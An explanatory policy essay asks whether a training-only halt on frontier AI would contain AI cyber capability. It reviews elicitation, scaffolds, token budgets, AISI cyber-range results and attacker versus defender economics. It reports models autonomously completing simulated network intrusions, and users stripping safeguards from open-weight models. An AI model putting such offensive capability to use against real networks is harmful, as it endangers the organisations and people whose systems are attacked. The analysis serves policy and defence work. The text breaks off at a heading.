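# Can a halt on frontier AI training contain cyber capability while deployed models stay in use?

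## What a training halt stops and how AI cyber capability is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Today's frontier models write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The same skills let them find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, which researchers call cyber capability. This capability helps attackers, but it also helps defenders find and repair flaws.

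Some proposals would stop the training of new frontier models once models become dangerous in cyberattacks. The narrowest version, a training-only halt, stops new training but does not restrict deployed models, which are those that people outside the developer can already use. Whether such a halt would contain cyber capability depends partly on how developers build and release models, and partly on what tests of cyber capability detect.

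### From pre-training to everyday use

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. In pre-training, the first large stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

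Post-training prepares the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results and penalises bad ones. A computer can often check results in mathematics and programming automatically, so the developer can repeat this process a great many times.

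The developer then joins the finished model to other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. It can use the resulting system internally, among its own staff, and can also release it to outsiders. While customers use the system, the developer keeps updating the model, often with more fine-tuning, because this is much cheaper than repeating pre-training.

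A training-only halt stops the pre-training of new frontier models, and therefore the post-training that would have turned them into products. Developers can still use their existing models internally and release any model whose training ended before the halt, and customers can keep using models already on the market as before.

A halt aimed at new frontier models could easily exclude updates to released ones. Fine-tuning a released model is training, but it is small in scale and starts from an existing model. Whether a halt covers such updates matters more than it did a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more training data.

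How a developer releases a model also determines what it can do about the model afterwards. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor those requests, refuse some, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

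*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, says that developers permanently lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors them. AISI also notes benefits for users such as hospitals and banks, which can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone. They can also depend on the model because the developer cannot later change or retire it, though this also means the developer cannot recall it.

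### Getting more out of a finished model

Training fixes a model's weights, but the capability people get from those weights varies a good deal. Elicitation means getting more capability out of an existing model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including asking the model for a plan, giving it tools, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Light fine-tuning also counts as elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes fine-tuning among the elicitation methods that testers should try when the developer means to publish the weights.

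A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to split up and check work. A bare chatbot can explain how to total a year's receipts, and the same model can total them itself when a scaffold lets it open the files, keep notes and check its sums.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Looking up a train's departure time takes very little. Comparing routes, fares and connections for a trip through four countries takes much more, and letting the model work for longer usually produces a better itinerary. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains two ways to use the extra compute. One long attempt lets the model explore and correct its mistakes, while many short attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

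Testers usually measure this in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A token budget is the amount of text that a model may read and write on one attempt. If someone asks a model to proofread a 300-page manuscript and the budget runs out at page 200, they don't learn how well the model would have handled the rest. AISI's cyber tests use budgets from 2.5 million tokens, about as much text as twenty novels, up to 100 million. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

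### Narrow tasks, cyber ranges and time horizons

Narrow cyber tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a short piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. The lowest level suits a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

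The grading makes results easy to understand, but only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are at expert level. If a new model always solves one expert task that an old model never solved, that task alone raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points. Narrow tasks also leave out most of what makes a real attack hard. An intruder has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines, which may take days or weeks.

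Cyber ranges are simulated networks meant to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The range that appears most often in the evidence is AISI's "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and it ends when the model has taken sensitive data from a protected internal database. Testers average the number of steps the model completes across attempts.

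AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole range. An earlier paper on the same range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so such estimates are rough.

In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive software and does not penalize models for setting off alarms. A noisy attack therefore scores as well as a stealthy one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Because of these limitations, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

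A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the technical skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long plan, and the step count does not show which. On AISI's second range, a simulated industrial plant called "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the office part of the network, so that failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, "Zero Energy", imitates a company that does sensitive research, with hardened security controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. It also reports that no security team, human or AI, responds to the intrusion. The network is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own premises,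 which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. Many real networks are less secure than a hardened range. But Haigh did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

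The third measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

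AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, given a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to AISI's own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months for the best models since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold rise per year.

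The 16-minute time horizon refers to human working time, and the model may need more or less time. A note published by METR (2026), the research non-profit whose method AISI borrowed, warns against reading "time horizon" as the length of time an AI can work independently.

The measure also has every gap of the narrow tasks it is based on, including the lack of defenders. It has a ceiling because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. By the spring of 2026, two models were solving nearly all of those six, even on the small budget of 2.5 million tokens. The results also depend heavily on the budget, and for recent models AISI found horizons several times longer at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

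AISI keeps the cap low and the scaffold simple so that it can compare successive models. Both choices make the scores understate what a model can do, while testing on an unguarded network makes them overstate what it could do to a real company. Nobody has measured how far these errors offset each other, so the scores are better evidence of which model is stronger than of how much damage either could cause.

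### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Developers need to decide what to do with such results. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets different duties for two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

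The Critical level is much more demanding. A model meets it if, with tools and no human intervention, it can find flaws of every severity that the software's makers do not know about and build working attacks on them across many hardened critical systems. A model also meets it if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

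OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to outsiders, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and suitable security while it develops the model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is a conditional training halt, triggered by one model's abilities.

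OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, it named Astra as its first Critical model, after delaying parts of the model's development and release.

The thresholds apply to what a model can do with good tools, so a model's rating can become outdated even if its weights don't change. OpenAI says it tests with the best scaffolds available, treats any single round of elicitation as a "lower bound", and will reassess as techniques improve. If developers stop training new frontier models but people keep using existing ones, will the cyber capability available to attackers keep rising? If so, can restricted access, monitoring and recall contain it, and how much does the next frontier model still matter?

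## The argument that a training-only halt is hollow

A training-only halt leaves people free to keep working on the models they already have, and some critics conclude that it would contain very little. Pieces of their argument appear in papers on AI regulation, in commentary on cybersecurity and in online debates about pausing AI. Put together, they rest on four premises:

1. Cyber capability belongs to a model together with the way people use it.
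2. Models in use on the day of the halt hold enough unused capability to cross the dangerous threshold.
3. A training-only halt leaves elicitation free to continue.
4. People who would misuse the capability can carry out that elicitation or copy it.

If all four hold, the critics say, the halt does not contain cyber capability.

### Gains that do not come from the base model

AISI's tests suggest that a model's capability does not depend on its weights alone, since recent models did much better with a larger token budget. If better tools and twenty times more computation hardly changed a model's scores, the argument that a training-only halt is hollow would fail at its first step.

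In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, classify such improvements by source. They call those that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training "non-model gains".

An inference gain comes from running the model with more computation. A systems gain comes from additions to the finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds that coordinate several copies, and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. An asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as specialised hardware, secret government expertise or a private list of undisclosed software flaws. Few people hold such assets, so asset gains matter mostly for what governments can do with a model. Many more people can achieve inference and systems gains, often together. For instance,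 tools help an AI agent recognise software flaws, and more computation lets it examine far more software.

Goemans and colleagues argue that these gains weaken what they call model-level governance, meaning rules and precautions based on a model's own capabilities. Developers mostly measure those capabilities before release, so the measurements become less informative as users add capabilities afterwards. The paper is about testing and safeguards rather than halts, but a training-only halt relies on the same assumption, that whoever controls training controls capability.

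Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already found that assumption in nearly every major AI law then in force or in draft. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can stay below that threshold and still gain capability by using more computation when the model runs. Similarly, some supporters of moratoria on new data centres accept that even a well-enforced moratorium freezes only some of the layers that make up AI capability, which include hardware, models and the methods people use with them.

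Goemans and colleagues concede that base models still limit what scaffolds and extra computation can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. For example, Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also expect complex scaffolds to gain more from better base models. This strengthens the case for a halt, because a halt would prevent those additional gains.

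Critics of a training-only halt argue that less skilled attackers can become more capable even if the most skilled do not. As people get more out of the models available to them, more of them become able to cause serious harm.

### How much existing models have left to give

A capability overhang is the gap between what people get from a model and what they could get from it. Those who think the overhang is large point out that hardly anyone has time to close it. Developers replace their base models about once a year and their flagship versions within months, so engineers move on before they have learnt what the old model could do. By contrast, thousands of researchers worked for years on ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018.

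A halt would bring those conditions back. Engineers who would have trained the next model could work on the current one instead, much as chipmakers turned to multicore processors once they could no longer make a single core much faster. According to WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, researchers thought that models older than Mythos Preview could already do advanced work on software flaws with a refined harness, another word for a scaffold. This is expert opinion without an accompanying measurement.

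Other researchers think developers have already used up much of the overhang. Reinforcement learning draws out a model's ability on tasks that a computer can mark, including many cyber tasks such as capture-the-flag exercises. If these researchers are right, most of the untapped ability lies in messier work, which in cybersecurity might mean a long intrusion into an actively defended network.

A fair test would be to give a strong team the best model from a year ago, a large budget and every known technique, then compare the result with today's best model. If the old model fell far short, its overhang would be smaller than the gain from a year of training. Even then, a critic could say that nobody had yet found the right scaffold. This makes the claim of a large overhang very hard to refute, which is a reason to trust it less.

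The amount of overhang the critics' argument needs also depends on when the halt begins. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Extra computation did little for the models of that time, and Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with making later models more responsive to it. A halt in 2023 would therefore have frozen models with less capability to elicit, provided it also covered reinforcement learning. A halt now would come after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so the critics could say that a dangerous model already exists without relying on any overhang.

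### What the proposals leave free, and for whom

The argument assumes that a halt would leave elicitation unrestricted. That assumption could be false only if the halt covered more than training, and actual proposals differ in how much they cover.

In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. The pause would last about ten years and include both the United States and China. Two members of the group, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described the proposal to Nautilus.

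The plan relies on continued use of deployed models to make the pause bearable. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries could keep benefiting economically from running models. They also expect a pause to make model-specific chips, which have one approved model's weights built into the circuits, more attractive because models would go out of date more slowly. Nobody could fine-tune such a model on the chip, but if the chips made computation cheaper, they would also make gains from extra inference cheaper. The plan can include one control on deployment, which is for manufacturers to build inference-only chips that run only models that have passed safety standards.

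*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a simpler version as a stopgap for the United States. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group admits that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models, and warns that companies might stockpile training data to use once the pause ends.

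A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further in restricting existing models. It would ban post-training them with more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already published. Scaffolds, extra computation and light fine-tuning would remain possible.

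The critics must also show that attackers could use this freedom. Goemans and colleagues observe that a company can keep a model to itself, whereas knowledge of how to build a scaffold spreads freely once people have it. Building a complex scaffold takes expertise, and testing it takes computation, but they cite groups with few resources that managed it. They also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in autumn 2025.

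Some security writers think the models have already spread too far to control. Uren (2026) argues in a Lawfare newsletter that open-weight models have closed the gap with the frontier. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes a similar claim about groups of small open models that work together, and predicts that people will share them without guardrails.

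These claims support the argument less than they seem to. Open models have improved largely because developers kept training new ones, and a worldwide halt could stop that once open models neared the frontier. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told WIRED in April 2026 that the world should prepare for capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. But much of that spread would come from rival companies' new models, which a halt could also stop. To show that a halt is hollow, critics need evidence of what attackers can get from models that already exist.

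The critics would be wrong about attackers if good elicitation required skills, money or secret assets that attackers lack. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important if performance depends on ever more computation at the time of use. Running a model for a long time costs money, even if downloading it is free. That cost is currently a weak barrier for tasks like AISI's, where even long attempts are cheap.

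### Four meanings of "contain"

Even if every premise is true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "contain" means. It could mean capping the highest capability that exists, slowing its growth, limiting who has it, or limiting the harm it does.

The critics' argument is strongest if a halt is meant to cap the highest capability. A single laboratory with a better scaffold can raise that maximum, so the critics don't have to show that attackers can copy anything.

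Suppose all weights were frozen for a year while people kept using the models. This is stricter than a training-only halt because it rules out even light fine-tuning. Engineers would still improve their scaffolds and customers would still buy more computation, so by the end of the year the best system could probably do things that no system could do at the start. These gains would be uneven and might be small. Some tasks would remain out of reach at any budget because they need a skill that the model lacks and no tool supplies.

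Slowing growth is a far easier standard for a halt to meet. To show that a halt fails even at this, critics would have to show that elicitation replaces nearly all the growth that new models would have brought, but none of their four premises is about rates of growth. AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months comes from tests with much the same budget and scaffold for each model, so most of that growth came from better models, which a halt would stop developers from training.

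Suppose a twentyfold larger budget made a model's time horizon four times longer. That would equal two doublings, or a little over nine months of the earlier trend. To keep up that pace, people would need another fourfold gain from the same weights about every nine months.

If containing cyber capability means limiting who has it, a training-only halt is the wrong tool, because everyone keeps the models they already have. It may even help lagging developers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training: a performance effect, where the same budget produces a better model, and an access effect, where a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. A halt stops the leading developers from using efficiency gains to advance the frontier, but if it still allows smaller training runs, developers further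 back can use the same gains to approach it.

A halt does limit access to models that nobody has trained yet. AI Futures Project notes that weaker American models would leave Chinese companies with less to steal or distil. Distilling means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In the reverse case, developers would keep training new models but never release them. The highest capability in existence would keep rising, but outside attackers would gain nothing from the new models unless someone stole or leaked them. Outside defenders would gain nothing either, and the public would have little idea how capable the models had become.

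Ord argues that the effects of greater inference compute depend on whether it serves outside users or training inside the laboratory. In this scenario, the new models could use that compute only inside the laboratory, where they could help train their successors. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. WIRED quotes one person who suspected that other companies were holding back models comparable to Mythos Preview.

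The four premises omit defenders, whose work also affects how much harm attackers do. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that the United States needs a long-term defence strategy that only its government can build. This is a reason not to rely on a halt alone, but a halt could support such a strategy. During a halt, harm could fall even as attackers' tools improved if organisations repaired their software faster than attackers found new flaws in it, but it could rise if repairs lagged behind.

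### The reply that a partial cap is worth having

Defenders of a halt can accept all four premises and still deny that the halt is hollow. Elicitation would continue, but attackers would not get the next model or anything people would have built around it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues more generally that even limited or temporary restraint can do significant good. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and his main concern is people losing control of AI rather than criminals using it for cyberattacks.

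Carlsmith's calculation addresses a different weakness in a halt, the steady improvement of training methods. He uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computation for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of holding off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He thinks those first years would also be the most valuable for safety research.

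His estimate does not carry over directly to cyberattacks. A rogue developer needs a large stock of chips to train a powerful model, but an attacker who improves a scaffold starts with a trained model. During the years that a halt delays new models, existing ones may therefore become much more useful to attackers within months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large the gains from elicitation are and on what defenders do with the time.

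Carlsmith also acknowledges that restraint has downsides. Progress can build up during a pause and then reach a society that has not adapted to it. Delay also does more harm if the world grows more dangerous in the meantime, which he treats as a reason to pause earlier, if at all. The same reasoning applies to cyber capability, because an earlier halt leaves weaker models in circulation, which are less useful to attackers.

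## More computation at the time of use

Letting a model work longer or try more often involves no training, so anyone who can pay for the computing time could still do both under a training-only halt.

### Longer attempts and feedback

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) divides the extra computation by where its information comes from. A model that reasons for longer, or drafts ten answers and picks one, can draw only on its weights and the question, which don't change while it works. A model that runs a program it has written and reads the error message gets new information.

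Cyber work offers plenty of such checks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that it suits extra computation because success is usually unmistakable (the attacker either gets the protected information or doesn't) and can pay enough to justify a large computing bill. Extra computation helps much less where feedback is weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points out of 100 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

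Long attempts also need help with memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. AISI's scaffold has the model summarise the earlier part of a long attempt and continue from the summary. Some of the gain from a larger budget therefore depends on the scaffold, and AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the budget's.

### Targets that allow another try

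Someone looking for flaws in a program can install a copy on their own computer and restart it from the same state after every failure. An attacker cannot reset a live network, where a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords and a failed intrusion may alert the security team. Wei and colleagues treat such targets as allowing a single attempt, so attackers have to make their improvements beforehand, on something that resembles the target.

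This protects a particular victim better than it protects everyone, because an attacker who wants money from any company can move on to the next one after a failure. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will make it worthwhile to attack a long tail of systems that criminals previously ignored, which would give such an attacker many more tries. The protection is weaker still for popular software, because attackers can search a private copy for a flaw that also exists at every organisation that runs the program.

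### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and 95% in 60. A model with that success rate may look harmless in a test of single attempts, but someone who can retry freely has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14. Retrying helps much less when p is very small. At 0.1%, 20 attempts give only a 2% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. If p is zero, retrying doesn't help.

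Average scores over many tasks rise more slowly than the formula suggests for one task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that on each of 128 mathematics problems, the model's chance of failing every time fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average across problems improved much more gradually, because the model soon solved the easy problems and the rest were nearly impossible for it.

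If p were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts. For a single task with p at 50%, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a more general rule, in which the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α is smaller when the set contains more very hard tasks. With α at 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

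Applying the formula to an average score can therefore mislead badly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long attempt, and the formula puts their chance of success at 72%. But that figure assumes the model has a 5% chance on every task. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, repeating the short attempts leaves the success rate at 5%.

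Real attempts are not independent either, because copies of a model share the same weights and so tend to miss the same things. In tests outside cybersecurity, AISI's software stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way. Some of the repeated answers were right, but few runs ended because they ran out of tokens. Wei and colleagues similarly found that an agent working on cyber tasks sometimes got stuck on one approach and kept issuing the same command. More attempts and longer attempts both raised the agent's scores, but each increase helped less than the one before.

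Splitting a budget into many attempts also makes each attempt shorter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The short runs scored 61% against 42% for the long run on expert-knowledge questions, but only 65% against 63% on advanced mathematics. Splitting the budget would probably not help much with a long intrusion either. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million each would probably all have failed.

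With enough tokens per attempt, retrying becomes useful again. AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished that range in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder reports that a later version finished it in six of ten. If those rates are right, three attempts with the earlier version would succeed at least once about 66% of the time, roughly matching one attempt with the later version. However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and a real company's network would not reset between attempts.

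### What larger budgets changed in AISI's tests

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capability of frontier models, studied larger budgets. Each tested models released through November 2025 on a selection of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of action and response. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

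In AISI's results, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain of the same size from computation alone therefore takes more tokens than the last. For example, going from 25 million tokens to 50 million adds about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but takes five times as many extra tokens.

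*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports cyber results for a longer run of models. Ten were tested on 71 narrow tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. Every model made five attempts at each task. AISI's software showed the models whether they had finished a task but gave no hints about partial progress. Later models solved more of the narrow tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved.

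The cyber results partly support the common claim that older models level off early while newer ones keep gaining. On the narrow tasks, the newer models gained more, but all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The study defines levelling off as a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On "The Last Ones", the oldest of the five models, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score. The later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the top, where it had few steps left to gain.

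When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the best models' rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours.

Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger token budget than at the smaller one. Developers have been training models that make better use of long attempts, and a halt would stop that improvement. People could still buy more tokens, but existing models would get no better at using them unless someone built a better scaffold or fine-tuned the models.

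Harder work also needs far more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Even the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens follow this pattern, which suggests that the work itself requires most of the tokens. The number of tokens needed for a given task may change as models become more efficient.

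### What an attempt costs

AISI reports that Irregular's attempts cost less than $1 for easy tasks and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI's own attempts averaged about $10.

Runs on the hardened Zero Energy range cost more, but were still cheap compared with a skilled person's wages. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same result at these prices.

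Irregular proposes cost per success as a more useful measure of whether an attack would pay. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. On hard tasks, cost per success is very high at small token budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would choose a budget near the point where cost per success is lowest, and so might never use the largest budgets in AISI's tests.

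Users also have to pay for the extra computation again with each new task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that gains from extra computation usually last only for the attempt that produced them, whereas gains from better training carry over to every later use.

Spending more on computation would do little to fix some failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. This does not prove that it had no chance of succeeding, but it gives an attacker little reason to keep paying for attempts. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of "The Last Ones" even with a limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short exercises in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* at least once, but it solved none of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest class in a separate test on real software and hardware.

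### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Defenders can buy the same computation, so the harm depends on which side gains more from it. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) lists the growing cost of inference among the developments that could favour attackers. Attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured offense and defense with the same basic scaffold. The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from security competitions. In the defensive test, the model searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated incidents. Each attempt could cost up to $2.10. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if every attempt had stopped at 80 cents.

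| Model | Attack score, 80 cents → $2.10 | Defence score, 80 cents → $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

For the first two models, the extra money improved attack much more than defence. A separate run of DeepSeek v4 Flash with a limit of $4.20 raised its defence score only to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues think that extra spending on attack lets a model explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start, while on defence it often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the important evidence.

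GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, however. The patterns differ partly because Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on attack. The defensive questions have also been public since 2017, and both models scored at least 50% on them without access to the logs. More computation won't improve an answer that a model already remembers. Kassianik and colleagues present the defensive result as a lesson about designing tests, not as a conclusion about security work.

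*HIDBench* (2026) provides some independent support. It tested whether models can spot an intrusion in a computer's records, using a majority vote over several answers. Going from one answer to three helped two of the three models a great deal, but going to five or seven added almost nothing. Voting helps a defender less than repeated attempts help an attacker, who needs only one attempt in twenty to work and can tell which one did. A defender with twenty conflicting answers about a suspicious login has no similar way to tell which are right, and acting on every alarm would overwhelm the staff. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) argues more generally that it is harder to confirm that a defence will hold than that an attack has worked.

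Not all defensive work has this problem. Software can check automatically whether a repaired program still runs and whether a known attack on it still works. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The models were much weaker than today's. The result does not show how many more flaws the teams would have repaired with more money, but it puts repair closer to attack than to detection in how easily a machine can check the work.

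Defenders can also benefit from the way probabilities multiply. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) considers a system that attackers breach only if every defence fails. With ten independent defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers together have about a 0.1% chance of getting through. By the same arithmetic, about 23,000 attackers would have that chance against twenty such defences. The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for repeated attempts, since one stolen administrator password may get an attacker through several defences. Extra defences also cost money and slow down the people who work behind them.

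The evidence suggests that extra computation gives attackers a modest advantage, mainly over defenders who have to detect and investigate intrusions. The evidence that it gives them an advantage over defenders who find and repair flaws before an attack is much weaker.

### Chips freed from training

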